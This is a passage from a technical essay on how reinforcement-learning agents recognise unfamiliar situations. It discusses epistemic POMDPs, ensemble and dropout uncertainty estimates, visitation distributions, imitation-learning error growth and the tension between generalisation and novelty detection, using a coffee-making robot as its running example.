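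They model this with what they call an epistemic POMDP (a POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process):

1. At the start of each episode, draw an environment M from the posterior P(M | D).
2. Let the agent act in M until the episode ends. It observes the state s but not which M was drawn.
3. Score the policy by its average return over many such episodes.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that this average equals the policy's expected return at test time, provided that the prior matches the distribution the real environment was drawn from, which is a strong condition. If the prior gives no weight to environments in which people value their vases, the best policy under the model will break the vases.

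One example is a robotic zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can peek through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. With only a few training zoos, the robot can learn to read every training map perfectly, so standard training teaches it to use the map. But if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, peeking would have been the better strategy. The map shows exactly where the otters are, so the state is fully observed, but the robot doesn't know how to interpret it.

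### The image-guessing game

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea with a game based on photographs of clothing. The agent sees one photograph and guesses its label. A correct guess ends the episode. The agent loses one point for a wrong guess and guesses again at the same photograph, up to 20 times. They trained the agent on 10,000 photographs with DQN, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action.

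In training, the best policy was to give the correct label at once, so the agent learned to output one fixed label for each photograph. On a new photograph, it either guessed correctly the first time or repeated the same wrong label until time ran out. Two modified agents matched its training performance and did better on new photographs. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other tried the labels from most to least likely.

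The difference can be large. Suppose three labels have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 given the evidence. An agent that always repeats the most likely label has a 40% chance of making 20 wrong guesses, so it makes 8 on average. An agent that tries the labels in order of probability makes an average of 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 wrong guesses. An agent with no memory can't tell which labels it has tried. Its best strategy is to guess at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which gives an average of about 1.7 wrong guesses. Always choosing the most likely label is optimal for a classifier that has only one guess, but it does badly here because the agent guesses repeatedly and ignores the information from its wrong guesses.

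### Why the best policy in training can be a poor choice

A policy can be optimal in nearly every environment that fits the data and still be a bad choice. Ghosh and colleagues prove this with two environments in which the agent can "stay" for no reward or "switch". Switching earns 1 point per step in the first environment, which has a probability of 99%, and loses points in the second. If it loses 100 points per step there, always switching earns 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01 points per step on average. Choosing at random loses half as much, and always staying loses nothing.

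In a second construction, two environments are equally likely, and the agent can stay or make either of two switches. Each switch earns 1 point in one environment and loses 2 in the other, so either switch loses half a point on average. An agent without memory should therefore stay, although an agent that knew which environment it was in would never do so.

The restriction to agents without memory matters because an agent that could observe and remember its reward would do better to try one switch, find out which environment it was in, and choose correctly from then on. That works when the first mistake is tolerable and the agent has time to use what it learns. It doesn't work for a robot that breaks a vase to find out whether people value it, because the vase can't be restored.

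### Acting on disagreement

Computing the best policy in an epistemic POMDP is intractable for image-based games, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with an ensemble of four policies, a method they call LEEP. Each policy trains on its own random resample of the training levels, which stands in for one environment from the posterior. During training, a penalty keeps each policy close to a combined policy, which takes the highest probability that any member gives to each action and rescales these probabilities to sum to one. For example, if two members both go left with 90% probability, the combined policy does too, but if one goes left and the other right with 90% probability, it chooses evenly between the two directions.

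With 200 training levels per game, LEEP had higher test returns than PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on three of four Procgen games and matched it on the fourth. With only 50 maze levels, PPO's test return fell during training until it was below that of its random starting policy, and LEEP avoided this decline. An ensemble without LEEP's penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, so having several policies accounted for only part of LEEP's improvement.

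LEEP did much worse in a later comparison. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) ran it on all 16 Procgen games in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, and it scored below PPO on 13. Its training scores were often low as well, such as 5.3 on one shooting game, compared with PPO's 29.0. In such games LEEP had failed to learn the task at all, possibly because its four policies divide the same amount of experience between them. The theory explains why agents should respond to their own ignorance, but LEEP's way of doing so helps only in certain games.

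Zisselman and colleagues use disagreement more directly. They train ten policies to earn reward and a separate policy to visit as many different states as possible. If enough of the ten agree on an action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it follows the exploring policy for a few steps to try to reach a state where they agree. This solved 83% of new mazes, compared with 66% for LEEP. It works because the exploring policy generalises well. Exploration scores were only 1.7% lower on new mazes than on the training mazes, while the scores of a policy trained for reward were 38.8% lower.

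Disagreement alone doesn't determine what an agent should do next, because that also depends on how much harm a wrong action could do. An agent that wanders through a maze loses only time. Where a wrong action could be disastrous, Zisselman and colleagues advise limiting the risk of exploration, for instance with a second ensemble that estimates how good each action is and steers the agent away from unsafe ones.

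### When the coffee robot should ask about the vase

A small calculation shows what else matters. Suppose that the coffee is worth 10 points and that breaking a valued vase costs 40. The robot can push on, ask its owner at a cost of 2 points, or give up for 0 points. If it asks, it pushes on when the vase has no value and gives up when it does. Let p be the probability that the vase is valued. The expected results are:

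- pushing on: 10 − 40p
- asking: 10(1 − p) − 2 = 8 − 10p
- giving up: 0

Pushing on beats asking when 10 − 40p > 8 − 10p, which means p < 1/15, or about 0.067. Asking beats giving up when p < 0.8. Between 1/15 and 0.8 the robot should therefore ask, and above 0.8 it should give up without asking.

| Probability that the vase is valued | Push on | Ask | Give up | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
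| 0.05 | 8 | 7.5 | 0 | Push on |
| 0.5 | −10 | 3 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.9 | −26 | −1 | 0 | Give up |

Asking, like staying in the two-environment example, is never the best action for a robot that already knows whether the vase is valued. It would do better to push on if the vase were worthless and to give up if it were valued. Asking is worthwhile only because the robot is unsure, so training a policy to be optimal in each known environment gives it no incentive to learn to ask.

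If the vase is an heirloom and breaking it is a loss of 400, the robot should start asking once p is above 2/390, or about 1 in 195, even though it is no more uncertain than before. The upper limit stays at 0.8, because a robot that asks never breaks a valued vase. At p = 0.05 it should push on past the ordinary vase but ask about the heirloom. If breaking the vase were a loss of only 6, the robot should push on even if it were certain that the vase was valued, because the coffee is worth more. The hypotheses would then agree on the action, so the situation would be inside.

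The penalty for asking for help also matters. If it were more than 7.5 points, asking would never be the best choice, and the robot should push on when p is below 0.25 and give up when p is above it. A detector that compares an unfamiliarity score with a fixed threshold can't make these distinctions. The decision to abstain depends on the stakes and the penalty for abstaining, as well as on how unfamiliar the situation is.

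The view's main weakness is that p can't be calculated from the training experience, so its value has to come from the prior. A defender can reply that a rough estimate is often enough. For the ordinary vase, asking is the best choice over nearly three-quarters of the possible range of p, so estimates of 0.2 and 0.7 lead to the same action.

### Estimating ignorance with neural networks

No one can list every hypothesis that fits a robot's training data, so practical methods rely on approximations. One method is to train several networks, called a bootstrapped ensemble, on different random samples of the data and use the variance of their predictions as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The networks should agree where the data constrain their predictions and differ elsewhere.

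Dropout provides an uncertainty estimate without the need to train several networks. It switches off a random selection of a network's units at each pass, and developers often use it during training to prevent overfitting. If dropout stays on at run time, repeated passes give different outputs, and their variance serves as the uncertainty estimate. *When to ASK* (2026), which describes agents that seek advice when uncertain, explains that this creates an implicit ensemble from one trained network with no additional parameters.

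Random network distillation measures how unlike the training data an observation is, without comparing hypotheses. The designer fixes one network with random weights and trains another to reproduce its outputs on the training observations. The second network's error tends to be larger on unfamiliar observations, so new paint on the walls could increase it sharply even if every hypothesis implied the same action.

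A good estimate should also separate ignorance from chance. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) describes a method for doing this with ensembles in which each member predicts a distribution of returns. Suppose an ensemble has two members. In the first case, both predict a return of 0 or 10 with equal probability. In the second, one predicts 0 with certainty and the other predicts 10 with certainty. The total variance is 25 in both cases, but the method attributes all of it to chance in the first and all of it to ignorance in the second, where more data or a question to the owner could help.

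### Ensembles against dropout

*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) is an early comparison of detection methods for agents that estimate the value of each action. In training, the agent always started on the left of a small two-room grid, and the goal was always on the right. The test layouts moved the start further right and the goal further left, one column at a time. The ensemble versions used one network with ten separate outputs. Some versions added the output of a fixed random network, which training reliably compensates for only where there are data. A situation counted as out-of-distribution if its uncertainty was more than one standard deviation above the training average.

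On the grid, the ensembles' F1 scores ranged from 0.674 for the mildest change to 0.958 for a much larger one. Dropout scored between 0.020 and 0.738, with no clear relation to the size of the change. On a lunar lander with a movable landing pad, the best ensemble reached 0.903 and dropout never exceeded 0.484. The ensembles' uncertainty also rose as the agent's return fell. Dropout's uncertainty dropped sharply between two layouts even though the agent was doing worse.

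The lowest ensemble score is weaker than it looks, because a detector that flagged everything would score 0.667 if half the samples were unfamiliar. The experiments also used small networks in two simple environments. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that dropout did badly because its sampled networks are less diverse than the members of an ensemble.

More recent evidence from image classifiers supports the same conclusion, but the differences are smaller. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods of estimating uncertainty. The table gives the AUROC for separating familiar images from foreign ones. "Near" foreign images resemble the training classes, and "far" ones differ more.

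| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |

Dropout beat a single network in only one of the four columns, by 0.001. The ensemble was best in every column, but its lead over the single network was tiny on the near ImageNet images. Several methods that represent uncertainty as a set of probability distributions did slightly better, with AUROCs of about 0.80 on near images and 0.83 on far ones. In the lunar lander tests by Mittag and colleagues, which did involve an agent, other detectors beat ensemble disagreement on every anomaly.

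### When every network makes the same guess

The most serious objection is that networks trained alike share biases, so they can agree even when training leaves the right action undetermined. Suppose a developer trains ten coffee policies on ten resamples of the training data, none of which contains a vase, with a reward that depends only on coffee. All ten policies may push a vase over. The hypothesis that people value vases still fits the data, but no member of the ensemble represents it, so the estimated p is close to zero.

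An ensemble contains only the hypotheses that its training procedure tends to find, which can be a narrow part of all those that fit the training data. Haider and colleagues saw a version of this problem when their dynamics models confidently made the same mistakes. Strong disagreement among an ensemble's members is therefore good evidence that training left something undetermined, but agreement is poor evidence to the contrary.

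One reply is to train for diversity. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) describes methods that change the training loss so that the members of an ensemble stay accurate on familiar data but disagree elsewhere. In simplified form, the loss is

average error on training data − β × disagreement on other inputs

where β sets how strongly training rewards disagreement. The same work uses differences among critics, networks that estimate future reward, to flag unfamiliar situations. This is the opposite of LEEP, which penalises disagreement because it needs policies that can work together. An ensemble that is good at choosing actions may therefore be a poor detector.

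Diversity training is also limited, because someone has to choose the inputs on which the networks should disagree. If these include every kind of unfamiliar image, the ensemble will also disagree about repainted walls, and it becomes another detector of images unlike the training data. A designer who includes only selected images has to think of vases in advance.

The amount of disagreement also does not provide the p that the vase calculation needs. If five of ten networks avoid the vase because the loss rewarded them for differing, that does not show a 50% chance that the owner values it. A larger β could produce more disagreement without any new information about the owner. Computing resources are a further obstacle. Ghosh and colleagues stopped at four policies because more would not fit in their graphics processors' memory without slowing training considerably.

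### Paint, the corner and the motor

Repainting the walls leaves the situation inside for anyone whose prior includes the belief that paint doesn't affect how to make coffee. A network trained from scratch has no such belief, so some policies in an ensemble might rely on the machine's shape and others on the wall colour. Their disagreement after the repainting would raise an alarm, but only because the networks had not learned that wall colour is irrelevant.

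The robot can work out the right route from the unvisited corner if it can tell where it is. If what it sees there is ambiguous, the right direction depends on which of several possible positions it is in, and the situation is outside. But turning round to look takes almost no effort, so the robot should explore before it asks anyone.

The weakened motor is outside if the plausible explanations require different responses. When the arm rises less than expected, the cup may be unusually heavy, in which case more force would help, or the motor may be failing, in which case the robot should put the cup down. A short test movement without the cup could distinguish between these explanations, much like the experiments Sontakke and colleagues proposed. Until the arm moves, policies in an ensemble that receive only camera images will probably all give the usual command, because the images have not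 changed.

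## Whether an acting agent's training experience has a definable boundary

All four views compare a new situation with the agent's training experience, so each needs an account of what that experience was. This is simple for a classifier, because its training set is fixed before training begins. But an agent's own actions produce much of its data. The coffee robot's experience depended on where its policy drove it, and the policy kept changing as the robot learned.

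### A distribution that moves with the policy

The visitation distribution describes how often a policy π reaches each state. In its discounted form it is

d^π(s) = (1 − γ) × [ P(s₀ = s) + γP(s₁ = s) + γ²P(s₂ = s) + … ]

Here P(s_t = s) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t if it follows π. The discount γ gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the values add up to one.

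Suppose the robot starts each episode in a hallway, turns left into the kitchen or right into the pantry, and then stays there. With γ = 0.9, the hallway always has a weight of 0.1 in the distribution. An untrained policy that picks a side at random gives the kitchen and the pantry 0.45 each. Once the robot has learned to turn left 99% of the time, the kitchen has 0.891 and the pantry 0.009, even though the building hasn't changed.

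The same shift complicates learning. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, state a standard result called the performance difference lemma, which compares a new policy with an old one:

V_new(s₀) − V_old(s₀) = [ average of A_old(s, a) ] / (1 − γ), with s drawn from d^new and a from the new policy

The advantage A_old(s, a) is how much better taking action a in state s is than following the old policy there. The average covers the states the new policy will visit, but the available data come from the old policy. PPO therefore limits how far each update can move the policy, so that the states the old policy visited remain a reasonable sample of those the new one will visit.

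Training produces a sequence of policies, each with its own visitation distribution, and a designer has to decide which of these distributions the boundary should enclose. The final policy's distribution is the easiest to sample, and Haider and colleagues fitted their detector to it. Such a detector would flag the pantry, even though the robot spent much of its early training there.

A replay buffer, the store of past transitions from which DQN and similar algorithms learn, gives a wider record. It usually discards its oldest entries, so it holds a mix of data from recent policies, in proportions that depend on the buffer's size and when training stopped. The widest record is everything the agent ever explored, which would include the pantry. But later training can overwrite what a network learned earlier, so the robot might no longer behave sensibly there. If an agent builds on a large pretrained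 model, its developer may not know what the record contains.

The experience an agent gathers during training can differ greatly from the behaviour of its final policy. Hamid and colleagues describe how reinforcement learning often concentrates a pretrained policy on a few high-reward behaviours. The experience gathered along the way can still be broad. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) compares robot policies trained by reinforcement learning with policies trained to imitate demonstrations. The reinforcement-learning runs covered more of the workspace and more gripper orientations, while the imitation policies' runs clustered along the demonstrated paths. The reinforcement-learning policy also recovered from failed grasps, which the study attributes to the wider coverage.

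The support can stay the same while the probabilities change, which makes it a steadier boundary, but it can also include situations that the agent would never meet in practice. Many agents explore by taking a random action with some small probability ε. With ε = 0.1 and five actions, every action has at least a 2% chance at each step, so throughout training the support includes every state that any sequence of actions could reach. If a state requires one particular sequence of 20 actions, its probability could be as low as 10⁻³⁴.

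### What counts as one experience

Even with the policy fixed, a designer has to choose the unit of experience. Each row of the table describes something that is new to the coffee robot only if the designer uses that row's unit.

| Unit | What could be new |
|---|---|
| Observation | A camera fault tints the image of the usual kitchen |
| State | The robot is in a second kitchen that looks identical to the first |
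| State-action pair | The robot stands in its usual place but makes a movement it never tried there |
| Transition | The usual command in the usual place moves the arm less far |
| History | The robot makes a second cup after the first, and each single step is familiar |

State, state-action pair, transition and history are progressively stricter units for judging whether experience is familiar. If a state is new, so is every state-action pair, transition and history that contains it, but a history can be new even if all its parts are familiar. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) notes that an agent that can't observe the full state may need the whole history to choose well. But an agent with five actions has about 95 trillion possible action sequences over 20 steps, so a detector that looked for exact repeats would flag almost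 every long history as new.

Some situations are new only as combinations. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) considers states that contain familiar objects in groupings that never occurred in training. These states lie outside the support of the training distribution, and exploring the training environment further or collecting more data from it can't produce them.

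The choice between states and state-action pairs matters most in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from a fixed dataset and can't try anything for itself. A familiar state can still call for an action that nobody took there. Many algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the return the agent should expect after taking action a in state s, by fitting it to

r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

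where r is the reward and s′ the next state. Suppose that in s′ the dataset contains only a careful pour, worth 5 points. The network also has estimates for three untried actions, which are all worthless, and its estimates happen to be 2, 4 and 8. The maximum selects the 8, so the network learns that s is better than it is, and the error spreads to the states that lead to s. An agent that could act would try the overrated action and find out that it was worthless, but an offline agent has no such correction.

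In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) call this shift between the state-action pairs in the dataset and those of the learned policy the central challenge of the field, and warn that it can lead to catastrophic overestimation. Some remedies penalise actions outside the dataset, while implicit Q-learning approximates the maximum value using only actions in the dataset. These methods respond to novelty during training, whereas most detectors do so once the agent is in use.

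### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, draw boundaries that don't depend on the training record. They divide the valid states of an environment according to a small probability α:

- **On-policy states** are those the agent reaches with probability greater than α by following its own policy from a permitted start.
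- **Off-policy states** are those that some other policy would reach with probability greater than α, but the agent's own policy does not.
- **Unreachable states** are valid states that no policy reaches with that probability.

An agent generalises well to a state if its estimate v̂ of the state's value is close to the return it actually gets, and that return is close to the best possible:

|v̂(s) − v_π(s)| < δ and v*(s) − v_π(s) < β

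Witty and colleagues use the term "repetition" for success on on-policy states, "interpolation" for success on off-policy states, and "extrapolation" for success on unreachable states. In the last two groups, the conditions apply to every action. A random pattern of pixels belongs to none of the groups because the transition function is not defined for it.

The threshold α excludes the extremely improbable states that made the support useless. An evaluator also needs only the trained agent and its environment, since the definitions don't refer to the training episodes. However, an evaluator can't use the division to determine whether the agent has experienced an off-policy state, because the agent might have visited it while exploring. The evaluator can be almost certain that the agent hasn't experienced a state only if that state is unreachable.

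Witty and colleagues tested the division on Amidar, an Atari game in which a player scores by crossing the line segments of a grid and loses by touching any of five enemies. The agent, a deep Q-network (DQN), received only the pixels. To create unreachable states, they built their own version of the game and changed one thing before play began. They removed enemies, moved one enemy along its path, added a line segment, marked up to four segments as already crossed, or put the player in a new position.

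A new position is unreachable even though the player may cross the same spot in every game, because it normally gets there after crossing other segments, when the enemies have moved. The agent did very badly both in this case and when segments were already marked, mostly standing still and often losing without crossing any segment. In one example, marking one segment reduced the reward by a factor of ten, although the agent was no further from finishing the level.

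Except for the removal of enemies, the new situations were not much harder in themselves. Agents trained with random starting positions earned 90% of the original agent's usual reward, and those trained with marked segments earned 77%. Even an agent trained without enemies earned only 14%, so a low score in that test is weak evidence of poor generalisation.

The agent consistently overestimated the value of off-policy and unreachable states, so its value estimates gave no warning that it would do badly in them. But the change was detectable in its last layer, because the states in which it did worst were also the furthest from the training states in the learned representation.

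An agent that began each training episode with 50 random actions earned almost twice as much reward in the unreachable states, even though no amount of exploration can reach them. Weltevrede and colleagues explain this with a small grid world that has four training versions, each with its own background colour. On the best routes, the colour predicts the right action perfectly, so an agent that sees only those routes can learn to follow the colour. An agent that explores also sees the same colour paired with other correct actions, so colour no longer predicts the action perfectly. This helps when the background is white. However, when Weltevrede and colleagues added random transitions to a DQN agent's replay buffer, the agent's value estimates became less accurate, although it did slightly better in new versions of a four-room maze.

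The Amidar experiment is an early result from one game and one type of agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test of several newer algorithms on about 30 variations of 17 Atari games. Most of the variations were chosen to make the games easier. In one, the player must cross a road where the cars stand still. Every type of agent scored significantly lower on the variations overall. The smallest drop was 20%, for agents that receive a list of objects instead of pixels, though an agent called IMPALA remained above human level on average. In a study of 128 people on 15 of the games, the human players adapted far better than the agents.

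In Pong, for example, agents did worse when the opponent's paddle stopped moving, because they had learned to locate the ball by watching the paddle, which normally follows it. Such variations change the game's rules as well as its states, so not all of them fit Witty and colleagues' third group. These agents all learned each game from scratch, unlike agents that build on large pretrained models.

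In the coffee robot's kitchen, the unvisited corner is off-policy, since another policy could have taken the robot there. The repainted walls and the vase are unreachable, if the designer's model of the environment allows for other paint and objects. The scheme doesn't cover the weakened motor, because Witty and colleagues treat a changed transition function as a separate problem of transfer learning.

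### How small errors carry an imitator away from its data

An agent can also leave its training experience through its own mistakes, even when the environment hasn't changed. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each state the expert visited. A small error takes the agent slightly off the expert's path, where the policy has less training data and is more likely to err again.

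Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the task. Let ε be the probability that the imitator chooses the wrong action in a state drawn from the expert's distribution, and let each of T steps cost between 0 and 1. Then

J(imitator) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

where J is the total expected cost. With an error of 0.01 over 100 steps, the extra cost could be as high as 100² × 0.01 = 100, which is the most that 100 steps can cost. The imitator may copy the expert correctly 99% of the time and still have no useful guarantee.

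Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed an algorithm called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), which collects data where the imitator goes:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
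4. Add the answers to the dataset, train a new policy on all of it, and repeat from step 2.

If a policy has error ε in the states that it visits itself, the bound becomes

J(imitator) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. When u is 1, an error of 0.01 over 100 steps adds at most 1. (The full guarantee for DAgger also includes a constant that does not grow with T.)

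The table compares the two bounds with an imitator that never recovers from its first mistake and receives the full penalty on every step from then on.

| Error of 0.01 per step | Extra cost over 10 steps | Extra cost over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic bound | 1 | 100 |
| Expected cost with no recovery | 0.5 | 37 |
| Linear bound, u = 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because an error of 0.01 is harder to achieve across all the states a learner reaches than along the expert's path. The linear bound also depends on recovery being possible. If the robot drops the only cup, even the expert can't make coffee, so u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

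Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that behaviour cloning performs better than the quadratic bound suggests. They train with the logarithmic loss, which is higher when the policy assigns lower probability to the expert's actions, and analyse whole episodes instead of single steps. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, the chance that the imitator departs from the expert's actions anywhere in an episode falls as the number of demonstrations grows, however long the episodes are. If that chance is 1% and each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the imitator's expected total reward over 100 steps is lower than the expert's by at most 1% of 100, or 1.

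This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell. With an independent error of 0.01 at every step, an imitator would depart from the expert in 63% of 100-step episodes, so the earlier example describes a much worse imitator. The new result requires a class of policies that includes the expert's, and a single policy that shares its parameters across all steps. Under these conditions, collecting advice online, as DAgger does, brings no general improvement. Foster and colleagues still expect online advice to help in practice, and think existing theory is too coarse to explain why.

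A game-playing agent can choose exactly the same move as the expert, but a robot arm that should turn by 10 degrees may turn by 10.01, so it departs from the expert at almost every step. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If an error of 0.01 grew by 10% per step, it would be about 0.026 after 10 steps and 138 after 100. The result holds even in stable systems, where a disturbance would die away if the policy did not keep reacting to it.

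The proof uses two systems, each with an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The demonstrations don't contain enough information to identify the learner's system. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would be a poor imitation. A learner that imitates well therefore destabilises one of them. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands eventually did better than every learned policy.

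The exponential result applies to smooth policies that are deterministic or equally random in every state. Policies that commit to several actions at a time, or that use diffusion models to generate actions, can avoid it in stable systems. In unstable systems, no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid it in general. Simple behaviour cloning also works if the expert's runs are spread widely enough around the usual path, because the data then show how to return to it.

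Offline reinforcement learning has a similar weakness. Park and colleagues measured how far a policy's actions were from those of a strong expert policy in the training data, in held-out data from the same source, and in the states the policy visited when it ran. They then let the agents continue learning by acting. In many of the six environments, this error fell in the states the policy visited but stayed flat in the training and held-out data. The error in the visited states was also the best predictor of performance. A policy tested on held-out data can therefore seem to have little left to learn when it still does badly in the states its own actions lead to. Park and colleagues also found that datasets with more varied states were generally better than datasets with better actions, even though adding variety meant adding noise to the expert's actions.

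### The best case for a boundary

The manifold hypothesis offers a way to define the boundary without listing every state. Researchers had long assumed that an agent's states lie near a low-dimensional surface, and Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025), in *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, derive a version of this from how an agent acts and learns. A robot with d_a motors can push its state in only d_a directions at any moment, however many numbers describe the state. They consider systems of the form

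rate of change of s = g(s) + h₁(s)a₁ + … + h_{d_a}(s)a_{d_a}

where g is how the state drifts without any action and hᵢ is the direction in which motor i moves it. Starting from a fixed state, the states that the learned policies reach within a short time concentrate around a manifold with at most 2d_a + 1 dimensions. The count consists of one dimension per motor for its direct effect, another per motor for how that effect changes as the state moves, and one for the drift. It doesn't depend on the number of dimensions of the state. In an earlier analysis of reachable states, Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2023), in *On the Geometry of Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, had given a lower limit of d_a + 1.

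The 2025 theorem rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that the environment is deterministic and changes smoothly. The policy is a network with one hidden layer, in the limit of infinite width, and its output depends linearly on its adjustable weights. Training uses very small steps and the true value of each action.

Some of the evidence comes from outside these conditions. Tiwari and colleagues recorded trained agents with ordinary one-layer networks in four simulated robot bodies, and the estimated dimension of the visited states was below 2d_a + 1 in each. One body they discuss, a running cheetah, has six motors, so its limit is 13. Its state is usually described by 17 numbers, so the theorem alone does not rule out much.

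Another test used a system with one motor and between 3 and 10 state dimensions. A suitable sequence of commands can drive this system to any state, but the states that randomly chosen network policies reached in a short time had an estimated dimension of at most 3. In Witty and colleagues' terms, the off-policy states fill the whole space, while the states near any one policy's path can form a lower-dimensional surface within it.

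### How much of the training manifold survives

The theorem supports a local version of the idea, because it describes a small neighbourhood of one state at one stage of training. The coffee robot starts from many states and runs for minutes, and the sheets around different starting points could together fill a region of higher dimension. Tiwari and colleagues suggest, without proof, that the paths from one state over the whole of training may still lie near a manifold of 2d_a + 3 dimensions, which would account for the policy changing during training.

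A manifold can mark the boundary of an agent's training experience only if it has an edge. Distance from the manifold can show that a state lies off it, but a state can lie on the manifold and still be far from any training data. To exclude such states, the designer needs a threshold on how often the agent visited each part of the manifold, and the distribution of visits changes with the policy.

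A state's place on the surface also doesn't reveal every important change. If one of the robot's motors weakens, that motor's hᵢ becomes shorter but, to a first approximation, points in the same direction. The robot's states may then stay close to the old surface even though its commands no longer have their usual effect. A theory of smooth motion doesn't cover jumps between separate states either, such as marking a segment as crossed in Amidar or a vase appearing on the counter.

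When demonstrations are confined to a narrow path, departures from the training data are easier to define, but Simchowitz and colleagues' results suggest that this is also when small errors can grow fastest. Data that spread out around the path make the policy safer but the boundary less sharp.

The training manifold is a reasonable local approximation for a frozen policy that controls a smooth physical system, but there is little support for treating it as a fixed surface that encloses everything an agent has learned. A developer can still define a boundary by freezing the policy, choosing a unit of experience and setting a threshold for how often the agent must have encountered it. The boundary applies only to that version of the agent, and the next policy update may move it.

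## Whether generalising better makes an agent worse at noticing novelty

Each policy update can also change the learned representation, the internal features that the network computes from an observation and uses to choose an action. Many detectors use these features too, so a change that helps the policy could hurt the detector. To generalise, a network has to respond in the same way despite differences that don't matter, such as the colour of the coffee robot's kitchen walls. But some part of the system has to register differences to detect novelty, so a network that learns to ignore more of its input may leave a detector with less information to use.

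### What a detector can't recover from the features

Let φ(s) be the features that the network computes in situation s, and let a detector's score be some function g of those features. If two situations have the same features, they also have the same score, whatever g is:

φ(s) = φ(s′) implies g(φ(s)) = g(φ(s′))

If the coffee robot's network computes the same features with and without a vase on the counter, a detector that reads only those features cannot detect the vase, no matter how much training data the detector gets.

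More often, the features of familiar and new situations partly overlap. For any detector that reads them,

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV

where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of features. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At a distance of 0.1, a detector with false alarms in 5% of familiar situations can catch at most 15% of new ones. Turning images into features can reduce this distance but never increase it.

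A policy that generalises well need not be hard to monitor. The robot copes with blue walls as long as its final action doesn't depend on their colour, and earlier layers of the network can still record the colour. A detector can also read the camera images directly. The conflict arises only if the network discards information that the detector needs. How often this happens is an empirical question, and most of the experiments use image classifiers rather than agents.

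### A theorem about classifiers trained to be unsure

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, argue that many leading detection methods achieve their results by sacrificing generalisation. These methods often use outlier exposure, which adds outlier images to the classifier's training. For detectors based on softmax probabilities, training adds a detection loss for each outlier x:

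L(x) = −(1/K) × [ log F₁(x) + … + log F_K(x) ]

Here F_k(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to class k. The loss reaches its minimum, log K, when all K classes have the same probability. The theorem then gives a lower limit on the classifier's error:

error on shifted images ≥ C − √( 2 × average of (L − log K) ) − 2d

The error on the left is the average cross-entropy loss on covariate-shifted images, such as noisy photographs of known classes. C is a constant that depends on the data and the class of networks.

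The middle term measures how far the classifier's predictions on foreign test images are from an even spread across the classes. If there are ten classes and the classifier gives one class 91% and the others 1% each on every foreign image, the term is 1.92. If training flattens these predictions to 28% and 8%, the term falls to 0.44, which raises the lower limit on the error by 1.48.

The quantity d measures how different the shifted images are from the foreign ones. It is the largest amount by which two networks of the given class can disagree more on shifted images than on foreign ones. If d is small, two networks that agree on foreign images must nearly agree on shifted images too. One of them could give every class the same probability on every image. A classifier that matches it on foreign images must then be almost as unsure about shifted ones, such as a noisy photograph of a cat.

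Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption that d is small by pointing out that foreign images are so diverse that some will closely resemble familiar or shifted ones. But d compares whole distributions, so a few close resemblances don't make it small if most foreign images look quite different. It also tends to be larger for more flexible networks, which can treat noisy cats one way and house numbers another. If d is large enough, the lower limit falls below zero and so doesn't rule anything out.

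The theorem also concerns loss rather than accuracy. A classifier that gives "cat" 28% and every other class 8% still labels the cat correctly. Such low confidence could do more harm in an agent, because many policies sample their actions from the predicted probabilities. A policy that gives the right action 28% would take a wrong one 72% of the time.

### Measurements of the trade-off

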